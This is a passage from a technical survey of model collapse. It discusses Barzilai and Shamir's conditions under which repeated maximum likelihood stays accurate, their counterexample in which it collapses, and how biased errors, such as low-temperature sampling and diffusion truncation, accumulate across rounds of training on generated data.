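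If all labels were real and the class contained a perfect classifier, the rate would be about 1/(nt). The second algorithm is slower because it learns from the model's mistakes, and a good model makes few. With α = 0.75 and an error of 1%, only one label in 400 contradicts the model. A learner who cared only about the last round could release bad models until then and recover the faster rate. Whether the faster rate is possible in every round is an open question. Neither algorithm takes computing time into account, and the second requires noise-free real labels, because with noisy labels a contradiction would not prove the model wrong.

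### Repeated maximum likelihood

When models produce whole examples, maximum likelihood can remain accurate even if no real data arrive after the first batch. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study this case under accumulation, with n examples per round, so after T rounds only a share 1/T of the data is real. Their main conditions are:

- the parameter set contains a ball around the true parameter θ₀, and different parameters give different distributions;
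- all the densities are positive on the same set of examples;
- the log density has three continuous derivatives in θ. Near θ₀ the second and third are bounded, and the first rarely takes large values;
- the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameters, is bounded away from zero near θ₀.

If n is at least a constant times (ln T + 1)²·(ln(7dT/δ))², where d is now the number of parameters, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate after T rounds lies within

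C·√(ln(4d/δ)/n)

of θ₀. The constant C does not depend on T. The batch size needs to grow only as a power of ln T, whereas the theorem of Dey and Donoho holds T fixed.

The proof follows the calculation for the mean. In round t, the estimate moves by approximately 1/t times the average gradient of the log density on the new batch, rescaled by the Fisher information. The latest model generated this batch, so the gradient has mean zero given everything that came before, and the errors do not accumulate systematically. Their variances add up to at most π²/6 times the variance of the first error. The rest of the proof bounds the approximation error, which stays small as long as all earlier estimates were close to θ₀. This part requires n to grow with ln T.

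The conditions are local, so the parameter set need not be compact. But the theorem applies to the stationary point of the likelihood nearest to a reference point, which may not be the global maximum. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks satisfy most of the conditions approximately. However, the Fisher information is zero in any direction that leaves the model's output unchanged, such as certain rescalings of the weights in a ReLU network, so one must first remove duplicate parameter settings.

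Consistency on real data is not enough for convergence in this setting. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions on [0,3] for which maximum likelihood learns the truth from real data but can collapse in the second round. Each distribution is a mixture of four parts, with a parameter a between 0 and 1/4:

- half the probability is uniform on [0,1];
- a share (1 − a)/2 is uniform on [0, 1 − 2a];
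- a share a/4 is uniform on [2,3];
- a share a/4 lies in a narrow spike somewhere in [2,3], whose width shrinks extremely fast as a grows.

The true value is a = 0, the uniform distribution on [0,1]. The likelihood of a real sample is highest when 1 − 2a equals the largest observation, so the first estimate of a is about 1/(2n). This model is very close to the truth, but it gives the interval [2,3] a probability of about 1/(4n). In about one run in five, at least one of the n examples it generates falls there. Moving the spike onto this example and making it as narrow as possible then greatly raises the likelihood. That requires a large a, so the second model puts a substantial part of its probability on [2,3], where no real example falls.

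As in Ferguson's counterexample, the collapse occurs because the likelihood can place a spike on a single observation, and a compact domain does not prevent this. The family violates the condition that all densities be positive on the same set. Barzilai and Shamir consider its lack of smoothness more important, because a slight change in a parameter can change the distribution drastically. This family depends on n, but they also construct one that works for every n, in which the number of rounds before collapse can grow as slowly as ln ln n.

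### Errors that do not average out

All the convergent estimates above depend on errors with mean zero. Suppose instead that training always shifts a model's mean by a fixed amount b from the mean of its data. If only the first batch is real, the model's expected error after t rounds of accumulation is b·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), which reaches 5.2b after 100 rounds and grows without limit. If every later batch contains a fixed share r of real data, the error instead approaches b/r. With 10% real data, the error levels off at ten times that of a single training run, and larger batches do not lower this limit.

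Low-temperature sampling, which favours probable tokens, is one source of such errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that language models trained on replaced data deteriorated faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. In diffusion models, another source is truncation, which means cutting the diffusion process short. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses training on a fixed mixture of fresh and generated examples, separates four kinds of error, and shows that truncation alone is enough to make the models drift away from the data distribution.

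Estimates of how much real data is enough therefore depend on which errors a theory includes and what it counts as collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues from a geometric analysis that prevention takes more human data than earlier work implied. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the conditions for stability include the share of real data, the quality of the first model and the growth of the sample. The paper studies a different kind of damage, in which labels from earlier models could lead a developer to discard relevant input variables before training the final model.
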